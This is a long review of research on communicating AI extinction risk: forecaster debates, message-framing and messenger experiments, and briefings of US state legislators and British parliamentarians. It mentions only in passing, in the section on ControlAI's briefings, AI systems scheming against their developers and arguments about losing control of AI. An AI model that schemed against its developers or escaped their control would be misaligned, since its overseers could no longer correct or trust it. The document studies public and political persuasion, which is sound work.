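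Some concerned participants thought that the sceptics had the chain backwards, because it was humanity's survival that required many things to go right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics left this point out of their summary of the concerned side's best arguments, although it came first in the concerned group's own list. The sceptics may therefore have understood each reason for concern but not how their opponents combined them.

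Other readers disagreed about what the sceptics' resistance showed. One thought the concerned side needed long arguments because it was predicting a break with history, while sceptics could point out that nothing similar had ever happened. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade forecasters with good track records was a strong sign that it was too weak to be an exception.

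The reply has some merit, but the organisers had picked sceptics who already held firm views. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% also can't consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of later raising their estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already contributes 0.1% to the average. A consistent sceptic should therefore have predicted a small shift. The sceptics' arguments didn't persuade the concerned group either, so the stalemate doesn't show which side was right.

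### Comparing minutes, an hour and weeks

| Setting | People | Average beforehand | Average change | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short argument read alone | 500 | 24% | +1.3 points | 20% | 15% |
| Public event of about an hour | 89 | 50.5% | +6.4 points | 33% | 7% |
| Eight weeks of debate, sceptics | 11 | 0.54% | −0.08 points | 5 people | 4 people |
| Eight weeks of debate, concerned | 11 | 28.4% | −4.6 points | none | 6 people |

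Prior knowledge may matter more than the length of a discussion. Participants in the long debate had formed their opinions before it began, and they changed their estimates little, as did the Harvard attendees with the most prior knowledge. The Harvard audience was also unusually receptive, so the table does not show that an hour is the best length.

The averages also hide how individual estimates changed. If 100 people read an argument, and 20 raise their estimates by 8 points, 15 lower theirs by 2 and the rest don't change, the average rises by 1.3 points. It rises by the same amount if the 20 go up by 29 points and the 15 go down by 30. The first audience has become slightly more worried, while the second has split, which would matter a great deal to a politician who needed its votes.

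Something similar happened on a small scale in the long debate. One concerned participant's estimate fell from 60% to 30%, partly because public attention to AI risk had grown, and that change alone accounts for more than half of the fall in the concerned group's average. The sceptics' median estimate rose while their average fell, so whether they appear more or less worried depends on which measure is reported.

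Some changes in people's estimates are noise rather than persuasion. AI Impacts had people answer with a slider, a text box or buttons that showed ranges. People who used the slider changed their answers more in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same point twice. Researchers could measure this noise by having a separate group answer twice without reading anything in between.

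### What a stated probability measures

People's starting estimates were also substantially lower with buttons than with the other answer formats, perhaps because options such as "under 1%" made a low answer seem acceptable. If the format alone can change estimates that much, a rise of 1.3 points is hard to interpret.

Ranges can also exaggerate small changes. AI Impacts converted each button into roughly the geometric mean of its range, so "1–5%" became 2.2% and "5–25%" became 11.2%. A person who moved from 4.9% to 5.1% would therefore count as having risen by 9 points. At Harvard, the median went from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. That 20-point rise is three times the change in the average, and 61% of people never changed their answer.

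People may also give estimates that don't reflect a considered belief. The Harvard survey labelled its 40–60% option "roughly a coin flip", and some people may have chosen it because they had no idea. In the AI Impacts survey, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. A commenter on that survey doubted that the median American really believed there was a one-in-nine chance of disaster, since the world would look quite different if people did.

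The measured effect of a message about AI risk can depend on the question people are asked. Wilson, an advocate of public outreach on AI risk, ran a pilot study in which 52% of people became moderately or much more concerned after reading a three-minute article about superintelligence. In the main AI Impacts survey, only 20% of people raised their probability estimates. The gap may partly reflect the different texts and readers, but concern can also grow without any change in estimated probability, for instance when an article makes a harm feel closer or more serious. Readers may also report more concern because they can guess the purpose of the study.

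People with very different estimates can want the same policy. Several sceptics in the long debate thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one said 1% counted as a high risk. Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity. Advocates don't need to raise such people's estimates to win their support for a law, though they may still have to persuade them that the law would work.

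## Which framings and messengers raise support for AI policy

People can support an AI law without raising their estimate of the risk, so some researchers ignore probabilities and test what a message makes people want to do. They vary the framing (which aspect of an issue the message puts first), or they keep the text the same and change who delivers it. In one test, messages about jobs beat messages about extinction. In another, a frightening article about AI catastrophe raised concern more than a hopeful one did. These results don't conflict, because the studies measured different things.

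### Jobs and children first, extinction last

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 short messages to find out which would make Americans most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The study surveyed 1,063 people in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the strongest and weakest of four randomly selected messages each time.

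Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Weapons of mass destruction had a modest score, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. The paper's abstract overstates this last result by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". It came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

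Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message can pull down the average. This happened to mental health, where participants disliked the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without that line, the theme's average was zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as strongest about as often as they picked them as weakest. A different warning about extinction might also have scored higher. The messages were all of similar length and too short for an argument like Carlsmith's, so the test shows how people respond to slogans.

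Participants also had to pick a strongest message even if none of the 18 would have moved them to act, so the test ranks the themes without showing how many people any of them would bring to a campaign. The winning theme also calls for caution because people in focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom connected that worry with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

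Weapons of mass destruction are both a catastrophic and a concrete risk, so their score complicates the paper's contrast between the two. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security raised that score. Even so, these weapons scored higher than inequality, which suggests that people don't reject a message just because the harm it describes is enormous.

### Three explanations for the last place

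Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people. Their test did not measure any of the three, and they acknowledge that they inferred them from research on other subjects.

The first reason is that people avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defensive, so they dismiss the message and cling to their existing beliefs. But messages about weapons of mass destruction presumably remind people of death too. The paper also credits *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion and policy. It explains this exception by noting that people in 1983 knew what had happened to Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. If such memories can overcome the fear of death, that fear is a weaker obstacle than the theory suggests.

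The second reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year is about 1,000 times larger after ten years, and most people guess far too low. People who make this mistake might find it unrealistic that AI could improve rapidly. However, the same mistake should also lead them to underestimate how many jobs AI will replace, so it may not explain why jobs came first.

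The third reason is that people engage more with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. This explanation fits the results best and has some experimental support, since people in Ashkinaze's experiments supported a policy more after writing a story about how the problem might affect them. But personal stakes can't explain the whole ranking. Messages about jobs and children did best among people aged 65 and over, many of whom have presumably retired, and people without children ranked the theme of children second. These groups may have been thinking of their families or of society.

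The six themes also differed in ways unrelated to these reasons. Participants may have thought job losses were more likely than extinction, or that a petition could do more about them. Researchers would also have to measure those beliefs to tell the explanations apart.

### Fear, hope and whether a law can work

Johanna Roniger, an Oxford master's student, tested the last of these beliefs directly in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. In her experiment, 1,200 Americans either read one of three articles or served as a control group. All three articles explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

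| Outcome | Article with the strongest effect | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Fearful | The mixed article came second and the hopeful one third |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Hopeful, but its lead could be chance | All three articles raised support above the control group's |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Fearful | Fearful readers were more supportive and hopeful readers less so |
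| Intention to read or talk about the risks | Fearful and hopeful both beat the control group | Effects were small, and both kinds of emotion went with stronger intentions |

The fearful article had a large effect on perceived risk. Of the people who read it, 9% gave the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of the control group. Support for regulation was highest among people who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were too small to rule out chance. A safer conclusion is that the hopeful article produced about as much support as the fearful one, even though it left readers less worried.

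Roniger suggests that the hopeful article won extra support because its readers thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible. Those two beliefs seem to have made up for the readers' lower level of fear, since people who felt afraid were more likely to support regulation. Feeling hopeful did not itself account for the extra support.

Belief in a remedy matters so much because the expected loss a law prevents depends on both how likely a catastrophe is and how much the law reduces that likelihood. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and that a law would cut that chance by a tenth, or one percentage point. An advocate could double the benefit she expects by persuading her either that the chance of catastrophe is 20% or that the law would cut it by a fifth. If she thinks the law would do nothing, she expects no benefit from it, however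 likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

Fear may weaken belief in some remedies. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans three published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards, readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence that safety testing could prevent harm. Their answers about humans losing control of AI did not clearly change. This could be a problem for advocates of mandatory safety tests, since the same article might convince readers that AI is dangerous and that the tests won't help. However, the researchers only compared answers before and after reading, and they asked different questions about testing each time, which may account for some of the drop.

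Roniger's evidence about effectiveness also has limits. She randomly assigned the articles but not what readers came to believe about regulation, so people who already liked regulation may have been more willing to say that it works. She used only one article for each emotional tone, and the hopeful one gave readers information about solutions as well as a different mood. Roniger says that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and asks readers to interpret the results with caution.

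Two other studies bear less directly on the same point. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of survey answers, found that people's views on whether current EU rules were adequate were among the strongest predictors of support for legal requirements. But a voter could think the current rules are inadequate and still believe that better ones would fail. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises advocates to move away from stories about inevitable harm and to explain how people can design AI for the public good. The advice draws on interviews, discussion groups and survey experiments with 8,255 Americans, according to the institute's *Methods Supplement* (2026). It fits Roniger's explanation, although FrameWorks focused mainly on issues such as bias and finished its tests in August 2024.

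### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics object to extinction warnings, even effective ones, because they expect them to reduce public concern about AI's existing harms. This objection is known as the distraction hypothesis. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments on this question between February and June 2024. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent. The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. The researchers first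 tested the ratings in the top two rows in February and the other two in May, then repeated all four tests in June with 4,800 new participants.

| Rating | First test | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (could be chance) |
| Likelihood of present harms within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |
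| Impact of present harms if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

Distraction would produce negative numbers in the last three rows. The only negative number is a 0.42-point fall in how serious people thought present harms would be. It narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons, and it disappeared in the larger repeat. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones. They gave the two about the same score for impact, which is surprising because existential harms could include the end of humanity. A ten-point scale may leave too little room at the top, or people may have been insensitive to the size of the harm, as participants were in some of the experiments on large numbers of deaths.

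These results are good evidence against the hypothesis that a few headlines about extinction make people care less about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence against the hypothesis that extinction takes up time and money that would otherwise go to present harms. That could happen even if nobody's opinion of those harms changed, because a person can raise both ratings at once but legislative committees have fixed hours and newspapers have limited reporters. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes makes the narrower claim that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

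### Scientists, insiders and people with money at stake

The best available experiment found that the messenger made almost no difference to how persuasive a warning was, though the experiment was about the environment and compared only two kinds of messenger. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) studied 2,142 Americans, who read a short text praising AI's potential to save energy, one warning about how much energy it uses, or neither. Each text came from either a scientist or a news outlet.

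Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to +100 (positive). The warning lowered ratings by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a news outlet. The positive text raised them by 20 and 21 points, respectively. Of the study's many outcomes, only people's preference for a fridge with AI features clearly depended on the messenger.

In this experiment, the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific authority. People can also measure energy use. Readers can't check a claim about a future catastrophe this way, so they may depend more on whether they trust the person making it.

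Other superficial changes to a message have also had little effect. Hou and colleagues gave another 718 people articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. Some articles described the software in human terms, such as how it "thinks", but this made little or no difference to readers' views. In an earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people supported AI more after reading a text that presented it as social progress than one that compared it to Pandora's box, but pictures of menacing film robots had no effect. In all three studies, what the text claimed about AI mattered more than how it was presented.

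The evidence on company insiders as messengers is only indirect. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked then, while searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero. Because scientists and executives signed together, we can't tell from the search data whose names attracted attention. In a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries by one of the organisations behind that research, 42% said that AI developers do not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% said that they do. This distrust could make executives less credible when they say a product is safe, but its effect when they say the product is dangerous is less clear.

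A financial stake could raise or lower a messenger's credibility. A warning from someone who owns shares in an AI company might seem sincere, because strict regulation could reduce the value of those shares. It might also sound like advertising, since saying that a technology could end the world implies that it is extremely powerful. Some critics argue that talk of existential risk helps technology companies by drawing attention away from the harm their products do now. An employee who resigns and gives up shares would avoid some of this suspicion, but listeners might still suspect a grievance or a book deal. Researchers could test how much this matters by giving people the same warning and randomly attributing it to a university scientist, a current executive, a former employee or a campaigner.

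Campaigners are already acting on their own guesses about which messengers will persuade people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April on an eight-week fellowship for online creators, including former climate activists and someone who had made videos about books. During the fellowship, each had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, such as automation or the risk of catastrophe. Studies of elections since the 1940s have found that voters take cues from influential people in their own communities, and a familiar creator may now fill that role. But the fellowship is only evidence of what campaigners think will work. Even a video with millions of views could owe its success to the creator's existing audience, and viewers might react differently if they knew a campaign had supported it.

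### Concern, laws and action need different messages

Fear raised perceived risk most in Roniger's experiment, so frightening people is probably the best way to make them worry. But worry doesn't necessarily lead to much more support for a law. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the negative texts lowered people's view of AI's environmental effect by 29 points but raised support for regulating AI companies by only about 5 points on a scale of the same length. Support was already fairly high, at 42 in the control group, so it may have had less room to grow.

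The best message also depends on the proposed policy and the audience's politics. Advocates of a new regulator need people to believe that regulators can succeed, and a hopeful article can help with that. Hope could hurt the case for a pause, because readers who feel hopeful about current safety work have less reason to want AI development to stop. Roniger notes that Republicans already saw higher risks from AI but were less supportive of regulating it. Making them more afraid would therefore do little to win their support, and advocates might do better to explain why a particular rule would work.

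Messages about jobs and children may also win support for the wrong law. A parent who worries about chatbots may be satisfied by an age limit, and a worker who fears losing her job may want money for retraining. Neither measure would stop a company from releasing a dangerous frontier model. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public pressure over everyday harms will lead to broader rules, such as safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which could also reduce catastrophic risk. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a single environmental agenda. But they accept that the process could stall at superficial measures such as parental controls. Their message test can't settle the question, because they didn't ask people which laws they wanted.

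Action is harder to bring about than support, and the people who act may differ from the average participant in a message test. In the five-country survey, Trippenbach and colleagues identified a group they call World Guardians, who vote and sign petitions more than most. World Guardians feel that their own jobs are relatively safe but are almost twice as likely as average to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations. A slogan about losing one's job might persuade the average respondent but have little effect on them. Both this study and Roniger's recorded intentions, which are an imperfect guide to action because signing a petition or calling a representative takes more effort than ticking a box.

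### What the warnings of 2026 can show

Trippenbach and colleagues argued that three years of prominent warnings about extinction had failed to mobilise the public, and suggested that much of the population might be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with such messages. The warnings multiplied in 2026, and the Philadelphia Inquirer described a wave of viral videos as AI was becoming a mainstream political issue and groups with Silicon Valley money were preparing to fight restrictions on the industry.

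If many people joined campaigns because of those warnings, the claim that people can't engage with extinction would be wrong. The October 2025 ranking could still be right, because a message about jobs might have mobilised even more people. The number of warnings in circulation doesn't test either claim, since it measures what campaigners and creators produce, and people may watch an alarming video without doing anything about it.

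Opinion data from before and after the surge would help. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes an automated survey that asks American adults every day whether they support further development of AI. By 31 May 2026, it had produced 766 daily estimates from 8,551 people. About 11 people a day is far too few to detect the effect of a single video, but a month of answers could be used to estimate support to within about five percentage points. A lasting fall in support during 2026 would suggest that something had changed people's minds. It would not show whether warnings of extinction were responsible, because people were also hearing about job losses and using newer AI systems.

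The ranking may also have changed. Trippenbach and colleagues thought inflation and the cost of living had probably raised the score for jobs, and their third explanation implies that extinction will become a stronger theme once people have experiences that make it easier to imagine. Repeating the test with the same 18 messages would show whether existential risk has moved up from last place. Adding a control group and a real petition would show whether any of the messages make people more likely to sign.

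## What happens when legislators are given evidence and briefings

Legislators' votes and bill sponsorships are public, so researchers can sometimes check whether new information changed what legislators did, but few have tried. In one field experiment, state legislators across the United States received emails about AI. In another, legislators in a single state received private briefings on bills about military veterans. Neither experiment dealt with a catastrophe. Campaigners have been arguing to legislators since 2024 that AI could cause human extinction, but most of the evidence on the results comes from the campaigners themselves or their allies.

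### Emails to 7,300 offices

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested whether stories or facts are better at getting legislators' attention. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email nearly all US state legislative offices, more than 7,300 in total. They sent each office one of six messages, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI policy that December.

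Some messages told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control messages only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each message also emphasised either technological competition or ethics. According to Schiff and Schiff's article for the London School of Economics, one story was about growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

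The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control messages, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. The gap was too small to show that stories work better, but the response to stories was still surprising because people who work on AI policy tend to assume that legislators mainly need technical expertise. Messages about ethics did as well as messages about competition among both Republicans and Democrats.

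These increases are relative, so a rise of about a third could mean going from 3% of offices to 4%, or from 30% to 40%. Only about 2% of the same legislators completed a survey the researchers emailed them that December, which suggests the starting point was fairly low, although a survey takes more effort than a click.

A click shows that a subject line or first paragraph made someone curious, possibly an aide, who may have closed the page after ten seconds. It doesn't show that anyone understood the argument, believed it, ranked it above other problems or acted on it. The control group's link to a think tank's home page was also probably less tempting than a story about a wrongful arrest, so some of the increase may reflect what the links offered rather than how persuasive the message was.

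The results are even weaker evidence of how legislators would respond to a multi-step argument. The police had already arrested Williams, so legislators did not have to estimate how likely that was. A story about AI taking control from humanity would describe something that has never happened, and a legislator could reject it at any step. The experiment also took place about a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few legislators had used a system like the ones that worry Carlsmith.

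Offices in states with little experience of AI policy also engaged more, as did offices in professional legislatures, which have more staff and longer sessions. Schiff and Schiff point out that legislatures meeting for a month a year probably have the greatest need for outside information but are the hardest to reach.

### Private briefings on real bills

Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, used the legislative record to measure how information affected legislators' support for bills. He worked for the Veterans Caucus, a group of legislators interested in veterans' issues, and briefed legislators one at a time on pending bills. He told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that he had prepared briefings on 16 bills and met about 75 legislators in a Southern state he did not name. He chose at random which bills to cover, so he could compare support for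 the bills a legislator had heard about with support for the others.

The briefings raised the number of cosponsors by 60% above the usual rate. Evidence from only one bill suggests that legislators used what they had learned. That bill had a drafting flaw, and legislators who heard its critical briefing were less likely to cosponsor it and to vote for it. The 60% increase alone could also have happened because legislators were being polite to a colleague's staff, or because the meeting reminded them that a bill existed.

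The briefings made legislators who were already inclined to support a bill more likely to do so, but did not convince those who were unlikely to support it. Suppose a chamber has 50 members who are sympathetic to a bill and 50 who are not, and 20 of the sympathetic members would cosponsor it anyway. If briefings persuade 12 more of them and none of the others, cosponsorship rises by 60%, to 32. The gap in support between the two groups would widen, and the bill would still need 19 more votes for a majority.

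Zelizer also found that information had the largest effect when it came from someone who resembled the recipient, and that legislators trusted groups of experts who differed in party and ideology. For AI risk, this would favour a panel whose members disagree about most things over a single committed campaigner.

The 60% and 34% increases are not comparable, because the first is in legislators' public support for a bill after a meeting with a colleague's staff member and the second is in clicks after an unexpected email from an outside organisation. Support for veterans' bills is also easy to win, since the legislators already had a written bill to consider and few politicians object to helping veterans in principle.

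The climate policymakers in Paris were harder to persuade, perhaps because many already had firm views or a national position to defend. A state legislator may have no opinion about a technical change to veterans' benefits, and Zelizer concludes that some legislators avoid taking positions because they lack information. The tasks also differed, since the policymakers had to revise a number and the legislators only had to add their names. At Harvard, newcomers to the subject were also swayed more than experts. If prior opinions explain these differences, a briefing on AI should have the most effect before legislators have formed a view and before their parties have taken a position.

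### How state legislators divided over AI

When Schiff and Schiff surveyed American legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, there were few party positions on AI for them to follow. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, combines the answers of 129 state legislators with studies of four laws passed between 2019 and 2022.

Sixty-five percent of the legislators said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Almost all (96%) supported the "careful management" of AI, but that phrase is hard to oppose. The legislators disagreed when the questions became more specific.

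| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to lighter oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automation of jobs | 30% | 18% |
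| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |

The sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance. Those who answered may also have been unusually interested in AI. The large gaps are more informative and match long-standing disagreements about the police, the armed forces and the size of government.

The four laws show how such disagreements can enter a debate about software. In 2019, an Idaho Republican proposed a bill requiring proof that the programs courts use to assess defendants before trial were free from bias. Opponents denied that there was racial bias to find, so the sponsor dropped that requirement and kept one that opened the programs to public inspection. The bill then passed unanimously. It was also backed by the American Bail Coalition, a powerful trade group whose members would lose business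 if courts used such programs to release more people without bail.

In 2019, Illinois passed a law with bipartisan support that required employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that required certain employers to report the race of applicants and hires. In Colorado, a 2021 law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote, with insurance associations on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. The state's stricter 2022 law on facial recognition won some Republican votes. Six academics had supported it, and only two witnesses, both linked to the security industry, had opposed it.

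Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can set off a partisan fight: how legislators define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who testifies, and which existing area of policy the issue becomes attached to. The study can't separate the effects of these four, because Colorado's two laws differed in all of them. It also covered only bills that passed, so it left out any that died because of partisanship.

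On this account, extinction risk starts with some advantages, because it is a new problem that neither party is identified with and academics are among those warning about it. But the proposed remedies, a licensing agency or a ban, are formal regulation, which 67% of the Democrats preferred but only 38% of the Republicans. Legislators from both parties could therefore agree that AI might be catastrophic and still divide along party lines over what to do. Jacobson and colleagues warn that early agreement on mild measures, such as telling people when a company is using AI, can hide this disagreement until someone proposes a stronger rule. They see signs that AI policy has become more partisan since 2022, as developers have organised their lobbying and legislators have moved on to stronger rules.

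### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI is a non-profit organisation that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Since late 2024, its staff have been asking British parliamentarians for meetings, explaining that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and inviting them to sign a public statement. García Martínez, who leads the organisation's work with Parliament, described the first months in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) and published a follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, in 2026.

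ControlAI (2026) has published wider totals, but the latest detailed figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They declare this conflict of interest, and ControlAI commented on their draft.

| Date | Briefings | British supporters | Source |
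|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 British parliamentarians, by one adviser | 1 in 3 of those she met | García Martínez |
| January 2026 | Over 200 parliamentarians | Over 110, and about 1 in 2 of those briefed | ControlAI |
| March 2026 | 279 lawmakers and over 90 US congressional offices | No new figure | ControlAI |
| 5 May 2026 | Over 160 meetings in Britain | 125, and 48.5% of those who were not already supporters | lgonza |

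The rows measure different things. The totals for January and March appear to include lawmakers in Canada and Germany, so the 110 supporters are not 110 out of 200. Some supporters also signed without a briefing. At a success rate of 48.5%, 160 meetings with one parliamentarian each would produce about 78 signatures, not 125. Of the 125, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. About 46 MPs, or 7% of the Commons, therefore supported the statement.

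In the United States, ControlAI has mostly met aides. By May it had briefed 18 members of Congress, along with staff at more than 90 offices. ControlAI's summary of its American work combines the two groups as "over 100 US members of Congress and staff". In Britain, 126 of García Martínez's 140 introductory briefings were with parliamentarians themselves. A success rate from the British meetings may not carry over to Congress, where the aides who are briefed then have to persuade the members they work for.

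### What the signatures commit people to

In the short campaign statement, signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". They add that specialised AI brings benefits but superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. They call on the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems.

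Staff and MPs who saw an early version of the statement told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians later did. Trippenbach and colleagues tested slogans on the American public and found that messages about extinction came last. However, people read a slogan in a few seconds, and these briefings lasted about 45 minutes. Nobody knows how many parliamentarians would have signed a milder statement.

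The wording also commits signatories to less than it first appears to. An MP can sign the sentence about extinction without believing that AI could kill everyone, because it only reports, accurately, what other people have said. In the last sentence, signatories ask the government to do something it had already promised, which makes it easier for its own MPs to sign. The boldest claim is the one about national security. García Martínez treats a public signature as a sign that a parliamentarian understands the issue and cares about it. It is certainly a stronger sign than a click, since colleagues, journalists and constituents can ask about it, but it doesn't show how likely the signatory thinks a catastrophe is or which steps of the argument they accept.

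### How campaigners explain the argument

García Martínez's advice leaves out most of Carlsmith's argument. She found that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI and used chatbots for small tasks, if at all. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems, so nobody in the office has time to study a long report.

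She therefore appeals first to other people's authority, giving the parliamentarian the list of scientists and company heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. She lets the parliamentarian read the names before she explains why the signatories are worried. If a campaigner opens by saying that AI could cause extinction, the listener asks how, and the campaigner has to defend every step of the argument at once.

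This seems to conflict with the AI Impacts survey, in which the appeal to expert opinion did worst. But the appeal in the survey gave a low figure for the risk, and García Martínez gives none. She also wants a different response, which is a parliamentarian's signature. Parliamentarians have to justify signing to colleagues and voters, and a list of Nobel Prize winners helps them do that whether or not it changes their own estimate of the risk.

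The explanation has to start from what the listener already knows. García Martínez avoids terms such as "AGI" and "frontier systems", and she explains how companies train AI systems before she describes such systems scheming against their developers. She looks for lines that a parliamentarian can repeat later, such as "AI is grown, not built". This means that engineers train a system on data without writing or fully understanding the rules it ends up following. She warns that an argument with too much technical detail may be convincing during the meeting but forgotten soon afterwards.

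Another of her arguments has only two premises, and neither involves a probability or a forecast about 2070. The first is that society makes companies prove that bridges, medicines and aircraft are safe before people use them, and the second is that AI is also a high-risk technology. She concludes that AI developers should have to prove that their systems are safe too. The comparison is the weak point, because engineers know how to test whether a bridge will hold a given load, while Carlsmith's third step concerns the possibility that nobody will know how to make an advanced AI system safe. A sceptic could also accept the conclusion for today's products without believing that AI poses any risk of extinction.

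Some objections show which step a listener rejects. One parliamentarian said that if a company's AI posed an unacceptable risk, its board would stop the project. This amounts to doubting Carlsmith's third and fourth steps, in which companies release dangerous systems despite the harm they may cause. García Martínez advises asking such people whether boards always prevent harm. The question is fair, but a "no" would show that the step is possible without showing that it is likely. Other parliamentarians suspected company heads of exaggerating the danger to attract investment. García Martínez replies that academics have given the same warning, and that some employees gave up valuable shares to speak out.

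One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing halfway through to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The briefer has since brought up practical next steps much earlier. Legislators in the United States have raised the same problem. According to lgonza, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk when ControlAI began its campaign. Yet in an earlier Politico report, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, Lieu said that fear of frontier models was not enough to legislate on and that he needed to know what harm a law was meant to stop.

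Lord Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, uses this kind of material to argue his case in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (February 2026). He cites the head of Anthropic, the director general of MI5, the UK's AI Security Institute and an international scientific report. He explains that competition pushes companies to hurry, but he gives no probability and does not set out the steps by which a new model could lead to a catastrophe, so his readers have to decide whether to trust his sources.

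### Would they have signed anyway?

ControlAI's figures can't show how much the briefings changed minds, because there is no comparison group. The organisation wrote to parliamentarians and met those who agreed, who were probably more curious or more worried about AI than those who ignored its emails. The success rate of one in two therefore applies only to parliamentarians who were willing to meet. It may also partly reflect persistence and rapport, since García Martínez recommends following up relentlessly and accepting the offer of a coffee.

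The way the campaign grew makes the numbers harder to interpret. She reports that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to find, and that each briefing produced steady gains until there were 40 or 50. After that, supporters introduced their colleagues, and interest spread among parliamentarians. Zelizer's dissertation, *Legislating while Learning*, treats cues from colleagues as one of the main ways legislators learn about bills. A later signature may therefore reflect trust in a colleague more than a judgement about AI, and if early supporters were mistaken, the same process would spread their mistake.

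lgonza compares the campaign with eight others in Britain and concludes that its recruitment speed was at or near the top. The ranking depends on who counts. ControlAI gained 125 supporters in 16 months, or about 94 a year, while Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained 246 in five and a half years, or about 45 a year. Zero Hour's supporters all sat in Westminster, however, and 192 of them were MPs. Counting only MPs, each campaign gained about 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months.

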